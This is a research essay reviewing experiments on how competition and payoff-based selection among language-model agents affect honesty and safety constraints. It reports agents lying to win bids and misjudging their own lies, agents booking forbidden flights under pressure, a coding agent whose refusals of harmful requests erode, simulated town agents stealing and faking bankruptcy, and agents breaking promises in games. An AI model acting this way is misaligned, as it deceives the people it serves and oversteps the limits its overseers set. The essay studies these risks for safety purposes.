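Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". To test whether deception could resist newcomers, researchers would need to introduce honest bidders into a population of liars and see how well the honest bidders did.

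In a simple version, a client must choose between two equally qualified bidders. When both are liars, each wins half the time, so lying is stable against honesty if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests with liars. Ying and colleagues did not test this. In their experiment, only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, it did so only once, and nobody copied the winners. The experiment therefore shows one step of adaptation, but not what would happen once the other bidder adapted too.

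The study came closest to testing an honest newcomer when it had agents revise their instructions under different guidance. This part used ten scenarios and three models (Gemini, Kimi and Qwen). The researchers advised some agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. They advised others to win at all costs. Gemini won every contest with the honesty advice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deception always wins.

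However, these agents still lied. They did so in fewer turns, about 40%, but the auditor counted between five and six false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with fewer than four after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of falsehoods. The agents' instructions also conflicted, because they still had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves. Since both groups of agents lied, the experiment can't be used to estimate what a bidder would lose by never lying.

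Ying and colleagues also tested whether a strategy developed in one scenario worked in nine others. Unrevised agents won between 11% and 22% of the new contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after deception-guided revision, while Qwen won 67% after honesty-guided revision. The researchers conclude that deception generalises and honesty does not. However, Qwen's two results differ by three contests, and its honesty-guided strategy also generalised fairly well, winning at least three times as often as the unrevised agents.

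Promising whatever the client asks for should transfer easily because it doesn't depend on what the bidder can do, whereas an honest bidder has to find a real advantage in each profile. This gives deception an edge as long as clients choose based on promises alone. If the online shop's client paid only after delivery on day 14, the junior bidder would earn nothing from its promise.

The agents' notes suggest that many false claims were intentional. After neutral revision, Gemini's notes recorded a decision to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, agents in the neutral and honesty-guided conditions identified every one that the auditor considered deceptive. After deception-guided revision, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of such statements. Some described a falsehood as bluffing or as a strategic necessity. A developer who relies on agents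 to report their own lies might miss more of them after deception-guided revision.

### Similar changes without a rival

Agents that have a goal but no rival help show what competition contributes. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which the rules stood in the way of the goal. One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried again. It then booked a flight as an "exception" because the trip was urgent. When the trip was not urgent, the agent instead explained that no permitted route existed.

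Under high pressure, GPT-4o passed 55% of the checks on whether it followed its rules, down from 71%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate fell further, from 69% to 47%, and its success rate also fell. All five models in the main comparison followed fewer rules under pressure, but only two achieved more of their goals, so breaking rules did not always help them succeed.

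Repeating the rules prominently helped one smaller model but not GPT-4o, which then passed only 51% of the checks under pressure. Telling GPT-4o to review its own plan did not help either. Jiang and Tang had slightly more success hiding signs of urgency and failure from the part of the agent that planned, and GPT-4o then passed 56% of the checks.

Constraints can weaken even when the task gives an agent no reason to break them. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds, without competing against other agents, and save the strategies that worked. With these strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

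In another of their tests, agents received records of past actions and their results. A customer-service agent that had earned good ratings after giving refunds began to offer them to customers who had not asked. When a user had been shot, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had worked before. Across 40 such cases, leading models chose an action with a good record but a bad effect on the user or the business more than 60% of the time. The refund habit formed without a rival, though competition from a shop with generous refunds might have strengthened it.

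Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, had agents repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement, with and without competitors. Without competitors, each agent received feedback only on its own work. With competitors, GPT-3.5 chose the most engaging tweet after each round, and every agent saw it.

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity, alone | Runs with rising toxicity, with competitors |
|---|---|---|
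| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 50.0% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that competition strongly reinforced the harm, but toxicity rose slightly less often with competitors than without. The differences are small, and the measure records only whether toxicity rose, not by how much. Both models are also old. Because every agent saw the winning tweet, the set-up resembles payoff-based imitation more than a contest in which losers get nothing. At least in this experiment, pursuing engagement was enough to produce the harm, even without competitors.

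The paper also tests a way to keep the agents within limits. Before it acts, the agent lists safety constraints for the task. It then drafts several candidate answers, combines the best and rewrites the worst. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops. With this method, toxicity rose in only 26% of GPT-4's competitive runs.

The extra safety requires more computation. In a separate test on tasks with software tools, a version with three initial candidates reduced unsafe behaviour from 18.8% to 4.4% of cases, with a small loss of helpfulness. But it used nearly five times as much text per task and took 9.3 seconds instead of 2.6. A customer who pays by usage or needs a quick answer would have a reason to choose the unconstrained agent, since the finished work would look much the same.

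### What a rival can add

A rival can change an agent's incentives by raising the standard it has to meet. Suppose a client rates bids out of ten, an honest bidder can reach 7, and each undetected lie adds half a point. If the client accepts any bid rated 7 or more, the bidder has no reason to lie. If the client chooses the better of two bids and the rival can also reach 7 honestly, the bidder can win by telling one lie. The rival can tie the score by lying too, and each then has a reason to lie again. Both would be better off if neither could lie, so their contest is a social dilemma.

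This escalation needs opponents that keep adapting. In El and Zou's tests, a trained model faced either its untrained version or the version trained by the other method, and neither side adapted to the other. In Ying and colleagues' main experiment, only one bidder revised its instructions. Both studies' results may therefore underestimate what happens when both sides adapt repeatedly, but they could also overestimate it, because real opponents and customers learn to expose lies. Bidders could challenge each other in the debates Ying and colleagues ran before any revision, yet every model still lied in at least 80% of sessions.

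A rival can also create the kind of pressure that Jiang and Tang studied. If one travel agent gets customers to Tokyo by 9 a.m. by ignoring a ban on flights, customers may come to expect that arrival time from every agent. An agent that could easily meet their expectations within the rules then no longer can. Competition here would increase the number of situations in which a constraint hinders the agent, even if it didn't change the agent's willingness to break the constraint.

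A better experiment would give two groups of identical agents the same goal, feedback and number of revisions. One group would have to reach a fixed score, and the other would have to beat opponents that were also revising their instructions. If the second group lied more, researchers could attribute the difference to competition. They could also strictly ban half of the agents in each group from making false claims, to measure how much the ban reduces success with and without a rival.

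### Claude agents in a mixed population

Rivals may influence an agent through their example as well as their results. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents, and the roles, tools and rules were the same in every town. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive and could vote to remove one another. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

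| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

These totals come from *Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website. The post says that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that an agent which behaves well among its own kind may pick up bad habits when it has to hold its own against less scrupulous neighbours. News coverage, including Desmarais's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, repeated the account of peaceful agents contributing to crime in the mixed town.

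The more detailed figures from Akkil and colleagues make the change look much smaller. The mixed town's two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three, which were two thefts and one act of violence. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the researchers' breakdown, while the company's post gives a total of 352. Kade committed crimes that no agent committed in the all-Claude town, but three acts by one agent are weak evidence that other models taught it to.

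Grok agents changed far more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them, but the all-Grok town collapsed within four days, so its agents may also have faced worse shortages. In the mixed town, crime levelled off when seven agents died. The researchers suggest that the population developed some restraint, but the deaths could also explain the change.

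Despite its low crime count, the all-Claude town also had more confirmed fraud than any other town. The researchers compared agents' statements with the record of their credits and confirmed 18 cases. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent one. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them by a Claude agent. On this measure, the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town, though there were only two of them there.

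Emergence AI designed, ran and assessed the towns itself. It says it ran each configuration several times with similar overall outcomes, but the published figures describe one run of each. It chose relatively cheap models, so its results may not hold for the strongest ones. It also says it is not making causal claims about the models. The company could test whether neighbours change an agent's behaviour by running many towns with the same two Claude agents and varying only the other eight.

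The agents were told not to steal, but they had a working tool for stealing. The software enforced other limits in the same towns, such as allowing agents to vote only when they were at the town hall. Akkil and colleagues recommend more limits enforced by software, which would hold however an agent's neighbours behaved. Removing the stealing tool would have prevented thefts through it, although agents could still have obtained credits by lying.

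The three survivors in the mixed town apparently included both Claude agents. Mira, a Gemini agent with 102 crimes, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The town never produced a new agent, although the survivors approved a proposal for one and published a letter to welcome it. Without new agents to inherit behaviour, the experiment cannot show whether the more law-abiding type would have spread.

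## Populations of language-model agents under selection

Unlike Emergence AI's towns, other experiments copy agents according to their payoffs, and their results appear to conflict. Selfish agents take over in some populations and cooperative ones in others, sometimes with the same model. Much of the difference depends on how many agents share the effects of one agent's choice and whether those agents can respond to that choice.

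### Strategies handed down over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program split them into pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how many units to give the other, which received twice that number. No two agents met twice, so they could not repay each other directly. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how much the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, so a generous agent could build a reputation.

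The six richest agents then survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models. Every agent in a run used the same model, so selection acted only on strategies.

Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Even with Claude, cooperation rose substantially in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold to grow, though five runs are too few to establish one.

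Selection may not be the main cause of these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If every generation changes the strategies it inherits in the same direction, the population will change even if the survivors are picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, so a later experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), includes a condition without selection.

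In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and became somewhat richer on average than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The option to punish can therefore support cooperation or damage a population, depending on the agents.

### 512 users who imitate better-paid peers

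Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, made Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini compete with each other. Each model wrote strategies in response to either "collective" prompts, which asked for traits such as altruistic or prosocial, or "selfish" prompts, which asked for traits such as self-interested or opportunistic.

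The model described its strategy in words, then turned it into a short program that played without further help. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. People can read these programs before using them. A typical Selfish program by GPT defects in the first and last rounds, and stops cooperating for good once fewer than half of the other players have cooperated in two consecutive rounds.

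The programs played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- *Public goods.* This is the game described earlier, with one unit per agent.
- *Collective risk.* Each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. If at least half of the group contributes, everyone receives two units.
- *Common resource.* Each agent takes either an equal share of a stock or half that much. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes half, and disappears for good if everyone takes a full share.

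Agents could see how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

In the simulated population, each of 512 users has an agent with a particular model and attitude. In every generation, each agent plays four games in random groups. Each user then compares payoffs with one random peer and may switch to that peer's model and attitude. The user doesn't see the peer's program, so after switching, the user's agent gets a random program of the new type. The probability of switching is:

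1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and β, the strength of selection, is 1 in the main experiment. A user switches with probability 50% if the peer earned the same, 52.5% if the peer earned 0.1 more, and 47.5% if the peer earned 0.1 less. The largest possible lead raises the probability only to 73%, so users often copy a peer who earned less. Still, a type with a steady lead of 0.1 would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 92 generations.

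In each generation, each user's attitude also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so does the model. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the total payoff of all players, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
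|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish agents took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The welfare score of 23% in the collective-risk game also counts as a collapse, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24%. Some Collective agents remained, possibly because random changes of attitude keep reintroducing them even if they always earn less.

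Small groups did much better, but they did not clearly favour Collective agents. If payoffs had no effect, the Collective share would change at random and average about 50%. The share rose above that level only in the common-resource game.

The winning model also varied between games. GPT's Selfish programs made up 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the common-resource game with groups of four, Gemini's programs made up 84%, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish. Gemini's Selfish programs were more likely than those of the other models to cooperate at the start, which was enough to preserve the stock in small groups. Welfare could therefore reach 91% even though 44% of the agents were nominally selfish.

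### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection is the likely reason. If half of the population is Collective, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of consisting entirely of Collective agents. These groups do very well, which raises the average payoff of Collective agents. For a group of 64, the chance of being entirely Collective is about one in 18 quintillion.

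Lucky groups are probably not the main cause of the effect. Luck evens out over more games, so the effect should weaken as agents play more. When Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, the Collective shares in groups of four were 40%, 19% and 54%, almost the same as before.

Small and large groups also differ in how much an agent loses by cooperating, which may matter as much. In the public goods game, a contributor's net loss is nearly twice as large in a group of 64 as in a group of four, because it gets back a much smaller share of its contribution.

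The other is an agent's influence on the rest of its group. In a group of four, each agent is one of the three others that its fellow members observe, so its choice can easily affect whether they cooperate next time. In a group of 64, it is one of 63, and the typical GPT program described above would rarely change its behaviour because of a single defector. A defector in a small group therefore risks losing the cooperation it exploits, while one in a large group can usually keep exploiting it as long as enough others cooperate.

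Population size can have the opposite effect to group size. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a different collective-risk game, in which six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent contributes 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group's total falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything the agents have kept. All six face the same risk, so an agent that contributes less than the others has a higher expected payoff than they do, unless the catastrophe is certain.

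Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of five models playing against each other and used them to simulate selection. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups in this population reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

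In a population of 30 that formed random tables, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This model almost always contributed its exact fair share of 2 units per round. A population of seven or eight agents was enough to change which model was favoured. When the population is a single table of six, an agent that harms the other five can still spread if it does less badly than they do. In a larger population, it also competes with agents whose tables reached the target.

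The result did not hold under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the competing models. Still, it illustrates the risk of copying the highest earner within each team. Huynh and colleagues also cite experiments by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups.

### How closely users follow payoffs

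Willis and colleagues repeated their simulation with weaker and stronger selection. If a peer earned 0.1 more, a user would switch with probability 50.6% at β = 0.25 and 60% at β = 4.

| Game and group size | Collective share, β = 0.25 | Collective share, β = 1 | Collective share, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Common resource, 4 | 61% | 56% | 12% |
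| Public goods, 64 | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Common resource, 64 | 36% | 19% | 6% |

Stronger selection reduced the Collective share in every case except the collective-risk game with groups of four. The advantage of small groups in the main experiment therefore depends partly on users paying little attention to results. If users followed results closely, most Collective agents would disappear from small groups too.

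The common-resource game shows that a program's behaviour matters more than its label. With groups of four and strong selection, the Collective share fell to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Gemini's Selfish programs made up 87% of the population but did not exhaust the stock. In the public goods game, by contrast, welfare in groups of four fell from 65% to 49%.

The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs, and any reason besides payoff for choosing an agent. These would all slow selection, much as a lower β does. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to where selection leads and do not estimate how fast a real market would get there.

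### Agreements and repeated play

The agents in these simulations could not make agreements, pay each other or single out a cheat. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents can do these things. Six models played four social dilemmas, and each was told to maximise its own points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

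One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms to the games:

- *Repetition.* The same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- *Reputation.* Agents change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
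- *Mediation.* An agent can hand its decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as "cooperate if both agents delegate, and otherwise defect".
- *Contracts.* Agents agree on payments in advance. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2, so cooperating pays more whatever the other agent does.

The agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and then voted on them. To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and applied replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

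| Mechanism | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the games, and selection drove it out. Some of its losses probably came from poor play rather than restraint. It also did worst with contracts and mediators, and it sometimes identified the best move in its reasoning but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

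Selection instead increased cooperation when games were repeated or when agents could use mediation or contracts. Models that used these mechanisms poorly earned fewer points and shrank as a share of the population. This does not show that selection favours constrained agents, because the models were trying to maximise their own points and usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. A contract makes defection unprofitable even for an agent that is willing to defect.

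The agent that cooperates most readily may not be the one that spreads. Tewolde and colleagues found Claude sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude earned 56% when all models had equal shares and 80% against the population that selection produced, where Gemini without reasoning earned 100%. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for Claude, because each combination of models played only three times.

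Reputation supported cooperation much less than the theory of indirect reciprocity suggests. Under the reputation mechanisms, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record yet. An honest agent gains little from a good record if its partners respond this way. Tewolde and colleagues did not apply replicator dynamics to reputation, because partners change every round and there is no simple payoff for one model against another. We therefore can't tell whether selection would have corrected the problem.

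### Promises and lies

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether messages, which unlike contracts do not bind the agents, help honest agents or liars. They used one small model, Gemma-3-12B, and gave each agent a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, so agents could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

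In some games, agents could send a short message every round. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents about 1%, and benevolent agents none. Honest agents used messages to explain accidental defections and suggest starting over. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. They had only 15 games per pairing, so they resampled the results 2,000 times to see how much the outcome depended on chance. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents was stable in 26% of the samples. With messages, selection drove deceptive agents out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70%. In that population, a benevolent agent earned 1.90 per round, a neutral one 1.84 and a deceptive one 1.63,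 so benevolence had only a small advantage over ordinary honesty.

The result changed in a public goods game similar to Cleanup, in which four players each either harvested apples or cleaned. When players could not send messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round, while the others earned 2.14 each. When they could, it earned 7.13 and the others earned 1.38. The deceptive agents often promised to clean and then harvested, while the others kept cleaning.

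As in other public goods games, the honest agents could not punish the liar without hurting one another, because they could not exclude it from the harvest. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not apply replicator dynamics to this game, but a rare liar with such a large advantage would probably spread at first. That advantage might shrink as liars became common and fewer agents cleaned.

A model's internal activations may identify liars better than its written reasoning does. The deceptive agents' private reasoning did not reveal which promises they would break, but a classifier that used the activations perfectly separated planned betrayals from promises that the agent meant to keep but broke because its move was randomly reversed. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises were of this second kind, so the test needs repeating. If the result holds, a marketplace with access to agents' activations could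 use such a classifier to exclude liars that their partners in a large group cannot punish.

### Whether newer models behave differently

To test whether better alignment training makes cooperation more robust, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used four newer models to repeat an experiment by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. In a population of 12 agents, a program repeatedly copied agents with higher payoffs and replaced others until only one of the three attitudes remained.

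The study used three styles of prompt, which gave 12 combinations of model and prompt. When populations started with equal numbers of cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents, cooperative agents won most often in ten combinations, and neutral agents narrowly won most often in the other two. Neutral agents also mostly cooperated, so selection had removed aggression without strongly favouring one kind of cooperator over the other.

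With the standard prompt, aggressive agents took over in similar shares of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2%) and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4%). For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 14% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. These comparisons give no sign that newer models are generally more aggressive under selection.

However, GPT-5.4 Mini also wrote the Selfish programs that dominated Willis and colleagues' large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict between the studies but does not settle whether the selection method or the scale explains it. The number of players seems a likely reason, because an aggressive agent soon faces retaliation over 1,000 rounds with one partner but may never face any in a group of 64. The studies also differ in which strategies compete, because each of Zúñiga Bolívar's populations used strategies from only one model.

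Cooperative agents had been winning partly because the aggressive agents' strategies were poor. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive agents' earnings rose from 61% to 91% of its cooperative agents' earnings, and the aggressive agents took over in 23% of runs instead of 2%. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, the same change raised their success rate from 12% to 59%.

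Aggressive agents also won more often in all 12 combinations when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake. If they also started with eight of the 12 places, they won between 52% and 77% of runs. This is close to the 67% they would win if copying were random, so even under these conditions selection did not strongly favour aggression.

### What the games measure

These experiments mostly compare general attitudes, which are weaker than safety constraints. Willis and colleagues ran their programs through every possible history of a seven-round game with four players. In the public goods game, Claude's Collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and Gemini's 39%. An agent that defects whenever cooperation seems hopeless may be sensible, but it does not keep to a limit when doing so would hurt it. The results therefore don't show how a strict rule would fare.

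A persona also does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played a prisoner's dilemma with the same incentives but different units. When none of the payoffs exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after "You are cooperative". An experimenter who counted surviving personas without checking how the agents behaved could therefore report the wrong type as the winner.

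A larger gap is that the games leave out harm to people who aren't competing, whom constraints are also meant to protect. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that competed for training data and overloaded small code-hosting websites until some went offline. The sites and their users suffered, although they were not competing for the data. In the common-resource game, everybody who suffers from overuse is a player, and the other games count only the players' payoffs.

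The results therefore cannot show whether the players' cooperation would help or harm outsiders. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents that cooperate well with each other may also collude, as do Tewolde and colleagues.

Small groups would not preserve a constraint that protects outsiders. Suppose Willis and colleagues' agents differed only in whether they would break into a stranger's server when doing so raised their payoff. If refusing lowered an agent's payoff by 0.05 on the simulation's scale, agents willing to break in would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 184 of the simulation's 2,000 generations. A group of four agents who all refused would also get a lower payoff than a group who were all willing, so selection between groups would favour break-ins too.

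## What selection does to traits it does not measure

In the break-in example, selection acts directly against the refusal. But agents can also become less safe when no customer objects to safety and no rival gains by dropping it. This can happen if safety is linked to a trait customers care about, such as price, or if people choose agents by a safety test that some unsafe agents pass.

### The breeder's equation

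Farmers who breed animals for one trait often change others by accident. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) showed biologists how to separate selection on a trait from selection on the traits linked to it. According to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023), a central idea of this approach was that selection and inheritance are distinct processes that can be studied separately. Selection determines which individuals reproduce, while inheritance determines how much of their difference from the rest of the population passes to the next generation.

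For a single trait, the response to selection is R = h²S. S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population average, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit. If people copy agents that cost $10 less to run than average, and new versions inherit half of that difference, the next generation costs $5 less to run, on average, than the previous one.

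With two traits, the response in each also depends on selection on the other. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, gives the equations:

R₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + Cβ₁

V₁ and V₂ are the inherited variances of the two traits, and C is the covariance between the traits, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness when one trait rises by one unit and the other stays the same.

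Suppose that trait 1 is the cost of running an agent and trait 2 is its safety, on scales that make both variances 1. Safer agents usually cost more, so C is 0.8. Customers want cheap agents, and the gradient on cost is −0.5, which means that an agent one unit more expensive than average, but equally safe, gets half as many copies as the average agent. Customers have no view on safety, so its gradient is 0. After one generation, the averages change by:

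cost: 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.5

safety: 1 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4

To keep safety constant, customers would have to favour it with a gradient of 0.4. Cost would then fall by only 0.18 per generation, so they would give up almost two thirds of the saving. With a weaker gradient of 0.2, safety would still fall by 0.2 per generation, even though customers were rewarding it.

These results depend on the covariance, C. If C were 0.2, safety would fall by only 0.1, and customers could prevent that drop while keeping nearly all of the saving. If C were negative, perhaps because careful agents cause fewer expensive accidents, selection for low cost would make agents safer.

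A study of Darwin's finches shows that survivors can differ from the original population in a trait that selection did not favour. Of 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977. The survivors had longer bills than average, and the next generation's bills were about 3% longer than the original population's. But the selection gradient on bill length, which controls for the other measured traits, was slightly negative. Bills became longer because selection favoured heavy birds with deep bills, and those birds usually had long bills too.

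Someone who noticed that the most widely copied agents were less safe could make the same mistake and conclude that customers disliked safety. Lande and Arnold avoided it by using multiple regression to estimate the effects of several traits on fitness at the same time. Researchers could do this for AI if they had records of each agent's cost, safety and number of copies. If they found that safety itself had almost no effect on the number of copies, making safety cheaper might help more than persuading customers not to avoid it.

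The estimates would be easy to get wrong. *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution* (Morrissey, Parker and colleagues, 2012) warns that the equation's predictions hold only if the analysis includes all the relevant causes. If expensive agents are also slow, and nobody records speed, the regression will attribute some of the effect of speed to cost. The equation also works only over a few generations. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) notes that the initial variances lose their predictive power as selection changes the population.

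A link between traits need not be permanent. Svensson explains that a population with correlated traits tends to approach the best combination by a curved path, and more slowly than it would if the traits were uncorrelated. If some agents are both cheap and safe, and customers reward both qualities, the population may eventually reach that combination, but it may become less safe on the way.

### A market that charged for words

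Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues produced this kind of change in a population of language-model agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), without a calculator.

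Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. (Tokens are word fragments, and AI providers usually charge for text by the token.) An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent.

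Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with agents whose prompts were rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents' prompts. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but success had no effect on copying. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
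|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets started out about equally harsh. The average agent lost roughly 215 units per round in the market that fined errors and 209 in the one that charged for tokens, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. But the markets selected for opposite kinds of prompt. Later prompts in the market with fines told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations, while those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

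Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it was linked to answer length, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection had not created the link. The link existed because the model had to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right. With a calculator, short answers could have been just as accurate, and the link would probably have been much weaker.

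### Why the population changed when no agent did

Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, how payment worked or that agents could go bankrupt. The agents received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, and each kept the same prompt until it went bankrupt or the run ended. The agents therefore could not have planned to cut corners, and none of them learned to.

Selection changed which prompts remained in the population. Some rewrites happened to ask for shorter answers, and agents with those prompts lost money more slowly, so the program copied them more often. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

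The neutral condition addresses the problem in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, where rewriting alone might have changed the population. Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because Claude tended to rewrite plain prompts to ask for more careful work. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 12 tests, but they could not rule out such a bias.

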